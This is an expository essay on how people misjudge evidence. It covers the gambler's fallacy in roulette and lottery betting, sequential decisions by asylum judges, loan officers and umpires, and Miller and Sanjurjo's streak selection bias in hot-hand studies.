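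Five hundred people recruited online were told about two decks of cards, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with more diamonds than spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. If 51 per cent of the green deck is spades and 51 per cent of the purple deck is diamonds, seeing a spade should raise the probability of green from 50 to 51 per cent. If both figures are 90 per cent, a spade should raise that probability to 90 per cent. The experiment used 16 levels of evidence strength, between about 50.5 and 95 per cent.

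Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards that should have raised the probability to less than about 64 per cent and underreacted to stronger ones. According to the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the data, a card that should raise the probability to 51 per cent raises it to about 52, and one that should raise it to 90 raises it only to about 83.

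They suggest that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but not how much it should change their beliefs. People therefore make a rough guess at its strength and shift the guess towards a typical value, so they overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. In support of this, the pattern was stronger among people who were less certain of their answers or had less practice at the task.

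The same pattern appeared outside card games. Basketball fans overestimated how much a basket in the first quarter changed a team's chances of winning, and underestimated the effect of one in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the options had months left to run, but not in the last two weeks before they expired. The evidence from markets is less direct, because nobody knows exactly how much each piece of news should have moved the price.

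Tversky and Griffin's manuscript contains an early version of this result. Fifty students saw 12 spins of a coin and judged whether it was a type that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The alternative was a type that lands heads half the time for some coins and a quarter of the time for others. Seven heads in 12 spins are weak evidence against the first alternative and strong evidence against the second, so the correct probabilities that the coin was the 60 per cent type are 54 and 95 per cent. The students' median answers were 55 and 65 per cent. They judged how well the results fitted a 60 per cent coin and largely ignored how badly they fitted the alternative.

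### Whether one rule fits

No single rule fits all of these results. The rule about weak and strong signals explains why people are too cautious about the urn, but not why they choose the wrong sample. If people only understated strong evidence as the fitted formula describes, they would give odds of about 4.6 to 1 for the 5 balls and 6.8 to 1 for the 20. Both are too low, but the larger sample still gets the higher odds. To prefer the smaller sample, people must also give too little weight to the number of balls. In a further part of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed participants several cards and found that they likewise reacted too little to the number of cards.

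Bastianello and Imas (2026) offer a more general account in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*. They propose that the strength of evidence depends on several features and that people pay limited attention to each. If people neglect only one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to another feature and overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The urn problem is a plausible example of this excess sensitivity, since people who neglect the number of balls judge by the proportion of red ones.

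An account this flexible can fit many results, but researchers can use it to predict a particular error only if they know which features people will overlook. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly underreact in experiments like those with urns, but mostly overreact when they forecast economic and financial figures. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict more overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence is noisy. The simplest rule, that people respond too little to sample size, fits the results for the urn, the spun coin and the thousand flips, but it does not explain why about half of Benjamin and colleagues' participants gave too much weight to an almost exactly even split.

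## Roulette tables and lotteries: betting that a result is due

*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, described two opposite mistakes among players of the French lottery early in the nineteenth century. When a number has not come up for a long time, he wrote, "the crowd is eager to cover it with stakes". Other players bet on the numbers that had come up most often. Laplace wrote that past draws ought to have no influence on future ones.

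The lottery drew five numbers out of 90 each time, so players could always find overdue ones. A particular number has about a 6 per cent chance of missing 50 draws in a row, which means about five of the 90 would usually be that late.

Laplace also saw people outside gambling believe that a result was due. Men hoping for a son grew anxious when they heard of boys born that month, because they thought girls would have to follow to balance the monthly totals. He suggested that they were treating births like draws from an urn with a limited number of balls, where drawing a white ball makes a black one more likely. Miller and Gelman (2018), in *Laplace’s theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases*, note that later researchers, including Rabin, built models on the same idea.

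### Twenty-six blacks at Monte Carlo

The most famous story about the gambler's fallacy comes from the Monte Carlo casino. In 1913, according to a news article from the University of Colorado Boulder, black came up 26 times in a row at roulette, and players began betting heavily on red after about 15. *The night the Gambler's Fallacy lost people millions* (Inglis-Arkell, 2014) gives the date as 18 August. Both accounts are popular retellings from about a century later, so the story is best treated as an anecdote, even with a precise date.

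A report of a roulette wheel landing on the same colour 26 times in a row could be true. On a wheel with a single zero, 18 of the 37 numbers are black and 18 are red, and a run of at least 26 of either colour begins about once in 133 million spins. A table with 500 spins a day would produce one about every 730 years on average, but 200 such tables would together produce one about every four years.

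If the story is true, the players' belief did not worsen their odds. Red had an 18 in 37 chance on every spin, so a bet on red lost 2.7 per cent of the stake on average, the same as a bet on black. After 15 blacks, the chance of 11 more was about 1 in 2,800, so anyone who bet on red throughout was very unlucky as well as mistaken. The belief increased the players' expected losses only if it led them to stake more than they otherwise would have.

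### Eighteen hours of video from Reno

Better evidence comes from a casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave the researchers Rachel Croson and James Sundali 18 hours of security video of one roulette table. The July 1998 recordings cover 904 spins and 139 players. Each player had chips of a different colour, so Croson and Sundali could follow each person's bets. The casino did not display past results, so players had to remember them. According to the economist Kevin He's *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), their main finding about colours was that players bet more on a colour after a long streak of the opposite one.

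Bets on single numbers were more mixed. For each player, Croson and Sundali tested whether a number's past appearances affected the chance that the player would bet on it. They accounted for favourite numbers and for the habit of leaving a winning chip in place because moving it seemed unlucky. About half the players they could classify avoided numbers that had come up often and about half favoured them, so an average over the whole table would have hidden both groups.

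Croson and Sundali also looked for signs that players believed they were on a lucky streak. After a win, 62 players bet on more numbers than they did after a loss, and 32 bet on fewer. Players who avoided recent numbers were more likely to be among the 62. They may have expected the wheel to reverse but their own luck to continue. Players also had more money after a win, which could explain the extra bets without any belief about luck. Croson and Sundali could not question the players, and the camera did not show how many chips they placed on each number.

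Data from casino loyalty cards are also hard to interpret. Kevin He reports that Narayanan and Manchanda found in 2012 that gamblers tend to lower their next bet after a large win and raise it after a large loss, but bet more as their total winnings for the visit grow. The first pattern looks like the gambler's fallacy and the second like a hot-hand belief, the expectation that a streak will continue. However, people may also bet more after a loss to break even, and more when they are ahead because they can afford to.

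### Numbers that have just won in Maryland and New Jersey

Lottery records cover far more players. In Maryland's daily game, the state drew a three-digit number and paid $500 for each dollar bet on it in the exact order. Each of the thousand numbers was equally likely, so a dollar bet this way returned 50 cents on average, whichever number the player chose. Clotfelter and Cook recorded the bets on 52 numbers that won in March and April 1988. The table uses figures that Rabin reproduces to compare betting on those numbers after they won with the daily average for the two days before.

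| Time since the win | Median level of betting | Range for the middle half of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 84% | 77–97% |
| 2 days | 66% | 60–72% |
| 3 days | 64% | 58–76% |
| 1 week | 75% | 66–87% |
| 4 weeks | 79% | 69–92% |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 72–109% |
| 12 weeks | 93% | 74–111% |

Betting on a typical number fell by more than a third within three days and had not fully recovered after 12 weeks. Rabin suspects the fall was smaller on the first day because some players had not yet heard the result.

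Sales may have fallen because some winners stopped playing, since everyone who had bet on the number in the right order had just won $500 for each dollar. Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran (2015) point out in *Predicting Lotto Numbers* that total sales cannot distinguish this from the gambler's fallacy, in which people think the number has become less likely.

New Jersey ran a similar game, but its lottery was pari-mutuel, which means the winners shared a fixed part of the money staked, in this case 52 per cent. A number that few people had chosen therefore paid each winner more. Tickets cost 50 cents, so the payout would have been $260 if players had bet equally on every number. Terrell studied 1,785 daily draws from 1988 to 1992. The last column of the table converts his average payouts into the expected return on a dollar.

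| Time since the number last won | Cases | Average payout | Expected return on a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | 8 | $349 | 70 cents |
| 1 to 2 weeks | 8 | $349 | 70 cents |
| 2 to 3 weeks | 14 | $308 | 62 cents |
| 3 to 8 weeks | 59 | $301 | 60 cents |
| More than 8 weeks | 1,622 | $260 | 52 cents |

A payout of $349 implies that players had staked about 25 per cent less on the number than usual. The averages for the first two weeks are based on only eight cases each, but the payouts decline steadily as more time passes since the number last won.

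In New Jersey, avoiding recent winners cost players money because a recent winner was as likely as any other number to come up and paid a third more when it did. But even a bet on a recent winner lost 30 cents per dollar on average, so nobody could expect to profit from other people's mistake. Compared with choosing at random, avoiding the numbers that had won in the previous two weeks cost a player about a quarter of a cent per dollar, because there were only about 14 of them among the thousand.

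Terrell calculated that, under New Jersey's rules, Maryland's betting pattern would have produced a payout of $396 for a number that repeated within a week. He concluded that the pari-mutuel prize had weakened the gambler's fallacy. That is possible, but the players in the two states may have differed in other ways, and the New Jersey figure is based on eight draws.

Racecourse betting is usually pari-mutuel as well. Rabin cites a 1985 study in which Metzger found that outsiders in the later races of the day had longer odds if an outsider had already won. Bettors apparently thought a second surprise was less likely. It is harder to call this an error, because a horse's probability of winning is not known, whereas a lottery number's is.

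### Individual players in Denmark

Danish law requires people who play the lottery online to identify themselves, so Suetens and colleagues could track the same players from week to week and distinguish those who changed their numbers from those who stopped playing.

Every Saturday, the Danish lottery drew seven numbers out of 36 on television. Suetens and colleagues studied 28 weeks of play in 2005 by 25,807 people who used a system in which the player picks between 8 and 31 numbers and the lottery combines them into tickets of seven. They chose this system because its users select individual numbers, whereas people who fill in ordinary tickets may be drawing patterns on the grid. The users were not typical players. They bought about twice as many tickets as other online players, and 82 per cent of them were men.

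More than half of those who played in consecutive weeks never changed their bets. The 8,224 who did were about 2 per cent less likely to pick a number drawn the previous Saturday than one that had not been drawn, and they bet about 3 per cent less money on it. These figures are for numbers that had not been drawn in the five weeks before that Saturday. The comparison includes only people who were still playing, so winners quitting cannot explain the difference.

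Players avoided a number drawn the previous week less if it had also come up in earlier weeks. Each further appearance in the five weeks before that draw raised the amount bet on the number by about 1 per cent, whether or not the appearances were consecutive. Streaks were too rare to study, and only one number in the whole period came up four weeks in a row.

By their estimates, a number drawn the previous week had to have appeared about three times in the five weeks before that to attract as much money as a number that had not just come up. Only about 5 per cent of the numbers drawn, or one every two or three weeks, would have such a record. Players therefore avoided most of the numbers that had just been drawn and favoured only the few that had come up unusually often.

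These effects are small compared with other preferences. Players chose the numbers from 1 to 5 more than 30 per cent more often than those from 32 to 36. Winners of the Danish lottery shared the prizes, so choosing a popular number lowered the expected prize, but a difference of 2 or 3 per cent in popularity had little effect. Players lost far more by buying tickets at all, because the lottery paid out only 45 per cent of its revenue.

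### A lottery with 23 winning numbers

In a lottery in southeast Asia, people rushed to bet on numbers that had just won. Kong, Granic and colleagues (2019), in *Judgment Error in Lottery Play*, compared this game with a Chinese lottery similar to those in Maryland and New Jersey.

The Chinese game draws one three-digit number a day. Kong and colleagues had 4,466 results from 2005 to 2017. They measured a number's popularity by the share of the day's sales that went to its winners, which averaged 49 per cent. By their estimates, this share was almost 30 percentage points below the number's own average if the number won again the next day, and about 10 points below if it won again ten days later. The share took around 60 draws to return to normal.

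The southeast Asian game draws 23 winning numbers out of 10,000, three times a week. Over a year, sales of a number rose by about 40 per cent immediately after it won. Kong and colleagues suggest that players see past winners come up again more often in this game and conclude that those numbers are more likely to win. Only about one draw in 20 shares a winning number with the draw before, but players may also notice numbers that look similar.

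The two games also differ in many other ways, including their players, schedules and prizes. To isolate the effect of how many numbers win each round, Kong and colleagues ran a simulated online lottery with 210 people. Each participant guessed a number from 0 to 9 in each of 40 rounds. When one number won per round, participants were 4.3 percentage points less likely to guess the number that had just won. When two or three numbers won, they neither avoided nor favoured recent winners on average. The experiment supports the idea that frequent repeats weaken the gambler's fallacy, but it did not reproduce the strong preference for past winners in the southeast Asian game.

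### Inferring beliefs from bets

The roulette table, the Maryland lottery and both Asian lotteries paid fixed prizes, so for a given type of bet, the choice of number did not affect the expected return. Players therefore lost nothing by betting as if a number was due, whether or not they believed it was. Rabin raises this objection himself, and adds that people might think harder if the mistake cost them money. In New Jersey and Denmark, where winners shared the prizes, players avoided recent numbers even though doing so did cost them money. This only partly answers the objection, because the cost was small enough to overlook.

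Researchers can also learn little from a bet about how strongly someone holds a belief. Someone who thinks red has a 51 per cent chance and someone who thinks it has a 90 per cent chance may both put a chip on red. A 2 per cent fall in betting on a Danish lottery number could mean that a few players were convinced it would not repeat, or that many were slightly doubtful. To measure the strength of a belief, researchers have to ask for probabilities, as Benjamin and colleagues did with coin flips.

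Some bets may not reflect beliefs about probability. A number that has just won is easy to remember, which could lead people to choose it without thinking it more likely to win again. Many players also bet on the same numbers every week, so their bets are not evidence of how they interpret past draws.

### Two good years in Rabin's model

Laplace thought the two mistakes he saw in the lottery were contrary illusions, and he did not try to reconcile them. In Rabin's urn model, both follow from the single error of treating independent outcomes like cards dealt without replacement.

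Suppose an investor is judging fund managers, who each year have either a good year or a bad one. The probability of a good year is 1/4 for an unskilled manager, 1/2 for an average one and 3/4 for a skilled one, and each year is independent of the others. The investor knows these rates but imagines that each manager draws from an urn of four balls that is refilled after every two draws. The urn has one good ball for an unskilled manager, two for an average one and three for a skilled one.

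Imagine an investor who is certain that a manager is average, and who treats the manager's yearly results as balls drawn without replacement from an urn containing two good balls and two bad ones. After a good year, only one of the three balls left is good, so the investor will think a bad year is due.

Two good years in a row are evidence about the manager's skill if the investor does not already know it. The table compares the true chance of two good years with the chance the investor calculates.

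| Manager | True chance of two good years | Chance according to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/4 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Skilled | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |

The investor underestimates the chance of two good years for all three kinds of manager, but the error is proportionally smallest for the skilled manager, whose urn has the most good balls left after the first draw. A skilled manager is 2.25 times as likely as an average one to have two good years (9/16 against 1/4), but the investor thinks the skilled manager is 3 times as likely (1/2 against 1/6). If the three kinds of manager are equally common, a manager with two good years has a 64 per cent chance of being skilled, but the investor puts it at 75 per cent.

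The investor makes both mistakes when forecasting the following year. After one good year, the correct chance of another is 58 per cent, because the manager is now more likely to be skilled. The investor also raises their opinion of the manager but thinks a good ball is missing from the urn, so they estimate 44 per cent. After two good years, the investor thinks the urn is full again, so only their raised opinion of the manager affects the forecast. They put the chance of a third good year at 69 per cent, when it should be 64.

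The same error can make people see differences in skill where there are none. Suppose all managers are average and the investor reads a long list of two-year records. A quarter of the managers will have two good years, a quarter two bad years and half one of each. The investor expects average managers to have one of each two thirds of the time, so the list seems to contain too many managers with two good or two bad years. With these urns, the only mixture that fits the list is half skilled and half unskilled managers, with no average ones. Rabin calls this fictitious variation and argues that it may lead people to pay for financial advice from advisers with no real expertise.

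A long record can produce the opposite mistake. A skilled manager's urn contains only one bad ball, so the investor thinks two bad draws from the same urn are impossible. But for a skilled manager, both years are bad in one pair of years out of 16. When this happens, the investor concludes the manager cannot be skilled, and eventually decides the manager is average even though three years in four are good. This mistake depends on seeing the order of the results. An investor who saw only the totals would eventually reach the right answer.

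### Limits of the urn and the revision of 2010

Refilling the urn after every two draws keeps the calculations simple, but it doesn't match how roulette players behave. In the model, a person who knows that a wheel is fair expects a reversal only on every second spin. A run of five blacks would make red seem no more likely than a single black does. Rabin says that an urn with a fixed chance of being refilled at each draw would be less artificial but harder to analyse.

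Rabin and the economist Dimitri Vayanos removed the urn in a second model, published in 2010. In it, people think good luck makes bad luck more likely for some time afterwards, with the most recent results counting most. They never suddenly forget the past, so if they are sure the odds are fixed, a longer streak can make them expect a reversal more strongly. This fits the bets against long runs of one colour in Reno.

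The new model also allows a manager's underlying quality or a player's form to change over time. People who expect too many reversals are surprised by how few they see. Kevin He explains that they may therefore suppose that the underlying probability rises and falls, even if it is constant. They then think a short streak is likely to end, but take a long one as a sign that the probability has risen.

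Suetens and colleagues describe how this could affect share prices. Investors who expect a company's good results to reverse will react too little to the first good news. If the good results continue, the same investors may decide that the company has improved and push its price too high. Rabin noted in his earlier paper that several other theories, some of which assume fully rational investors, explain the same price movements.

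The Danish data offer a more direct test, because the model predicts that the same people should make both mistakes. Among players who reacted significantly to past draws, 55 per cent avoided numbers from the previous week and also favoured frequently drawn ones. If they had chosen at random, 25 per cent would have done both. The result supports the model, but the model requires players to doubt that every number has the same chance, despite watching a machine draw the numbers on television.

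In Kong and colleagues' simulated lottery with one winning number, participants avoided a number after it had won once or twice in a row and favoured it after four wins in a row. This matches the model's prediction, but a four-win streak occurred only once in the 40 rounds. Kong and colleagues doubt that theories about streaks apply directly to most real lotteries, because streaks are so rare in them.

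Other researchers think that the source of the outcomes matters more than the length of the streak. They think people expect a streak to reverse when a machine, such as a roulette wheel, produces it, and to continue when it comes from human performance. This could explain why players in Reno bet against a colour but seemed to trust their own luck. Guryan and Kearney found that a lottery shop sells many more tickets after selling a big winner, which may be a similar case if customers think of the shop as lucky. But players avoided recent winning numbers in one of the Asian lotteries and sought them out in the other, although machines chose the numbers in both.

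## Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires

A roulette player who bets on red after a run of black has only past spins to go on, but a judge who has just granted asylum to two people also hears evidence about the third. If the judge expects good and bad cases to alternate, that expectation can affect the decision only by distorting how they weigh the evidence. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for this distortion in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups were slightly less likely to say yes after a yes than after a no, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

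### Borderline cases

Suppose half of all cases deserve a yes, and an official says yes whenever a case is more likely than not to deserve it. The official should start each case with a 50 per cent chance of a yes being right, then adjust for the evidence. An official who thinks of cases as balls from Rabin's imaginary urn of ten, half of them good, will instead start at four ninths, or 44 per cent, after a yes and at five ninths, or 56 per cent, after a no. The table shows how likely this official then thinks the case is to deserve a yes.

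| Evidence in the case | Correct probability | After a no | After a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 in favour | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 1.1 to 1 in favour | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 1.1 to 1 against | 48% | 53% | 42% |
| 4 to 1 against | 20% | 24% | 17% |

The strong cases get the right decision whether the previous decision was a yes or a no. The two borderline cases each get the opposite of the previous decision.

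In this example, the bias can change a decision only when the evidence is weaker than 5 to 4 in either direction. If one case in ten is that close, the chance of a yes is ten percentage points lower after a yes than after a no. The bias changes about half of those close decisions, or 5 per cent of all decisions, because in the other half the evidence already favours the answer the official is leaning towards. Chen and colleagues' general formula for the share of decisions changed is 2 × d × a(1 − a), where d is the drop in the chance of a yes after a yes and a is the overall share of yeses.

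### Asylum cases

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 American immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted 29 per cent of the applications. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in order of arrival. A surge of refugees from a war zone could bring many strong cases at once, but that would make successive decisions more alike. Chen and colleagues also checked the applicants' recorded characteristics and found that the case after a grant was, if anything, very slightly stronger than usual.

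Across all the decisions, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. Many judges grant or refuse nearly every application from certain countries, so few of their cases are borderline. Without those judges, the drop was 1.1 points. The drop was 3.3 points when the two cases also came on the same day and either both applicants had come forward themselves or the government had begun proceedings against both.

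By the formula, a drop of 3.3 points means that the order of cases changed about 1.6 per cent of decisions. This matters because applicants may face prison or torture if they are deported. But the figure applies to only 23,990 decisions, about a sixth of the total, and the records do not show which decisions were wrong.

### Loan files

The loan officers took part in an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper had run in India for another purpose. The 188 officers were recruited from commercial banks to review old loan applications, six at a time and in random order. A loan counted as good if a bank had approved it and the borrower had not defaulted. The officers knew that their decisions would not affect any applicant.

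The experimenters assigned each session one of three pay schemes. The flat scheme paid 20 rupees for approving any loan and nothing for rejecting one. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for rejecting any loan and nothing for approving a bad one. The strongest paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and took away 100 for approving a bad one.

Under flat pay, officers were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. The other two schemes showed no clear effect. Among officers who usually approved between 30 and 70 per cent of loans, the drop was 22.5 points under flat pay and about 5 points under the others. The 22.5-point drop is the most dramatic result in the study, but it comes from fewer than 300 decisions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 35 points.

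The order of the files was random, but their quality was not quite independent. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so if the first loan was good, three of the remaining five were good, and if it was bad, four were. An officer who knew this would have been right to expect some alternation. However, the experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. If the officers had worked out the pattern anyway, they should have used it most when accuracy paid best, but they reversed themselves least under those incentives.

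The balance of good and bad loans would also have had little effect by itself, because the officers were poor at telling them apart. They approved 78 per cent of the good loans and 62 per cent of the bad ones. At those rates, the balanced sessions would produce a drop of only about half a point.

### Balls and strikes

When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire must decide whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate that extends roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. If it did, the umpire calls a strike, and if not, a ball. A tracking system in every major-league stadium records where each pitch went, so researchers can check whether the call was correct. Chen and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012.

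Pitchers choose where to throw, so the order of pitches is not random. Chen and colleagues therefore compared calls on pitches in the same place, accounting for speed, spin and the state of the game. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, and 1.5 points less likely if the batter had not swung at a pitch in between. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another strike after a called strike, so errors in measuring location would probably hide the effect rather than create it.

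*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) cites research showing that umpires' calls vary not only with the pitch's location but also with the pitcher's status, how the catcher receives the ball, and the count (the number of balls and strikes on the batter so far). The count could be a particular problem, because each called strike changes it. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing pitches thrown at the same count. At one ball and one strike, for example, the strike may have come first or second.

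The effect is real but small. It changes about one call every two games.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a yes drops under different conditions. The figures for time spent on a loan file come from a fitted curve.

| Decision | Larger drop | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, by nationality | 6.2 if the same as the previous applicant's | 2.0 if different |
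| Asylum, by the judge's experience | 4.8 with less than about 8 years | 1.6 with more |
| Loans, by pay | 8.1 under flat pay | 0.7 under the stronger scheme |
| Loans, by time spent on the file | 12.7 after one minute | 3.3 after three minutes |
| Pitches, by location | 3.5 within 1.5 inches of the zone's edge | 0.2 if the call is obvious |

The result for pitches is what we would expect from the example of the borderline cases. Umpires call 99 per cent of obvious pitches correctly, so their expectations about the next pitch can change almost none of these calls. Expectations have more room to affect close pitches, of which umpires call only 60 per cent correctly.

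Pay, time and experience may work the same way. An officer who studies a file carefully has better evidence and so relies less on a prior expectation. Experienced judges may therefore expect alternation as much as anyone, but show less bias because they read the cases more confidently. Experience also seemed to help individual judges over time, so the difference is not simply due to the more biased judges leaving.

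It is less clear whether the time between decisions matters. The asylum effect was about twice as large for cases on the same day as for cases on consecutive days, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence on streaks is also mixed. The next table shows how much less likely a yes was after other sequences of decisions than after two noes in a row.

| Last two decisions, in order | Judges | Loan officers | Umpires |
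|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| No, yes | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Yes, no | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

The drop is largest after two yeses in all three groups, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. But for the judges, the difference between the drop after two yeses and the drop after a single recent one could easily be due to chance. For umpires, that difference is clear only when the data include calls with a swing in between. Loan officers reacted more to a yes two files back than to one on the last file, which the theory does not predict.

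### Quotas, learning and fairness

A judge who wanted to avoid granting too many applications would also tend to say no after a yes. None of the three groups had a quota, but people can set their own. A quota depends on the number of yeses, not their order. "No, yes" and "yes, no" both contain one yes, but judges and umpires reacted mainly when the yes came last. This test does not rule out a self-imposed quota for the loan officers. The better argument in their case is that the experimenters paid them by results and told them there was no quota.

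Decision-makers might instead be learning about the pool of cases, and raise their standard after a good case because they now expect more like it. The umpires are the best evidence against this, since the rule book sets their standard and they have made thousands of calls. Learning also doesn't obviously explain why judges react so much more to the last case than to the one before it.

Officials may also want to look even-handed to people who think a fair judge's decisions should alternate. The loan officers had little reason to care about this, because their banks might see their overall accuracy but nobody would see the order of their decisions.

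Umpires also have a motive to make up for a doubtful call against a team by favouring it on the next pitch. That motive should make the effect strongest after a mistake, but the drop was 1.8 points after a correct call and 0.7 after an incorrect one. Concern about appearances may still play some part, because the effect was slightly larger at important moments in a game and perhaps in front of the biggest crowds.

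The loan officers' decisions show that people can reverse themselves without an audience. Judges may still be influenced by theirs, because the reversals in the three settings may not share a cause.

### Comparison with the previous case

Another explanation is a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was good. Someone with the gambler's fallacy expects a weaker case before seeing it, while someone subject to a contrast effect compares the two cases after seeing both. Both lead to the same decisions, so it is hard to tell from records of decisions which one is responsible.

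Chen and colleagues tried to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast effects by looking at the quality of the previous case. If contrast were the cause, an outstanding case should hurt the next applicant's chances more than a case that barely earned a yes. They found no such pattern among judges or loan officers. But they had to estimate the strength of asylum cases from the applicants' characteristics, and for loans they relied on the officers' own ratings. If those measures were poor, the test could have missed a contrast effect. For umpires, the drop was slightly larger after an obvious call, which fits contrast. In a 2014 draft, Chen and colleagues called contrast effects unlikely to be a major cause, but in 2016 they wrote that they could not completely rule them out.

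Newer evidence from interviews favours a contrast effect. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. The order of candidates was close to random in both. A yes for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points for the grant, where the average chance was 37 per cent, and by about 13 points for the jobs, where it was 31 per cent.

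Each candidate also saw two other evaluators, whose ratings gave an independent measure of the candidate's quality. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that a stronger previous candidate lowered the next one's rating even when the interviewer's vote on the previous candidate was the same. Two yes votes in a row had no extra effect, although the gambler's fallacy predicts one. In the job interviews, a candidate with strong cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's cognitive score more than their leadership and teamwork score. This pattern fits better with interviewers comparing candidates skill by skill than with interviewers expecting a bad candidate to follow a good one.

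These results weaken the case that the gambler's fallacy drives the asylum decisions, because judges also assess people one after another without a precise standard. They are less relevant to umpires, who judge pitches against a fixed zone, although contrast could still affect where a pitch seems to have gone. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) reuses the umpires' calls to study how well people's earlier decisions predict their next one, but no one has yet independently tested the original finding on new seasons.

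Not all professionals reverse themselves, either. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite a 2023 study by Jin and colleagues in which physicians tended to repeat their previous decision.

Warning people may not be enough. In early 2023, the grant programme began telling interviewers about contrast effects and how to counteract them. The influence of the previous candidate did not detectably change, and the results rule out a reduction of half or more. Interviewers with experience from earlier rounds were no less affected, whereas asylum judges with more years on the bench were. The effect was about half as large after a break of an hour or more, and stronger when consecutive candidates had more in common. In a simulation, Radbruch and Schiprowski reduced the effect by about 40 per cent by reordering the grant candidates so that similar ones rarely followed each other.

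## Basketball shots and the outcomes that follow a streak

Most of the people in the earlier cases expected streaks to end, but nearly all basketball fans, players and coaches believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky looked for the hot hand in shooting records, found no sign of it, and called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". For about thirty years most researchers agreed with them. Then two economists, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo, found that the main test in the 1985 study was biased against finding a hot hand. The bias came from a mistake about small samples, a kind of mistake that Tversky had studied for years.

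### The shooting experiment at Cornell

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky asked 100 basketball fans about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) report in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the fans, on average, expected him to make 61 per cent of his shots after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss.

Records of real games are a poor test of this belief, because after a few hits opponents may guard a player more closely and the player may try more difficult shots. The three psychologists analysed some professional games and also ran a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Each player shot from a distance where they made about half their attempts, and moved to a new position after every shot. Twenty-three players took 100 shots each, and the other three took 90, 75 and 50.

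The researchers compared each player's hit rate immediately after three or more hits in a row with the rate immediately after three or more misses in a row. The average rates were 49 and 45 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the players' shots were like coin tosses.

For a player whose chance of a hit never changes, the two shares are not equal on average in a record of 100 shots, although the comparison assumes they are.

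### Three flips of a coin

*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) explains the error with a fair coin. Someone flips it three times and writes down the result of each flip that follows a head. The table shows what they write down for each of the eight possible sequences.

| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | |
| TTH | none | |
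| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences give the person something to write down, and all six are equally likely. The average of their shares is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 per cent. But the six sequences contain eight written results, and four of them are heads, so the pooled share is 4/8.

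Three of those four heads come from HHT and HHH, which have two written results each. Averaging over sequences gives these two the same weight as sequences with only one result, so the heads get too little weight.

Miller and Sanjurjo's general proof involves picking one written result at random from a sequence. The chance that it is a head equals the average share of heads. Suppose the first of the three flips is a head, so the person writes down the second. If the second is a tail, it is the only written result and must be picked. If the second is a head, the person also writes down the third, and the second is picked only half the time. When the second flip is picked, it is therefore twice as likely to be a tail as a head. The third flip's outcome doesn't affect which results are written down, so when it is picked, heads and tails are equally likely. The second and third flips are picked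 equally often, so the overall chance of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or 5/12.

The same thing happens in longer sequences. A head that continues a streak adds another result to the list, which reduces the weight of each result already there. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that in any finite sequence of at least three independent outcomes, the expected share of successes after a streak is lower than the true probability, unless the streak is so long that only one flip could follow it. They call this shortfall streak selection bias.

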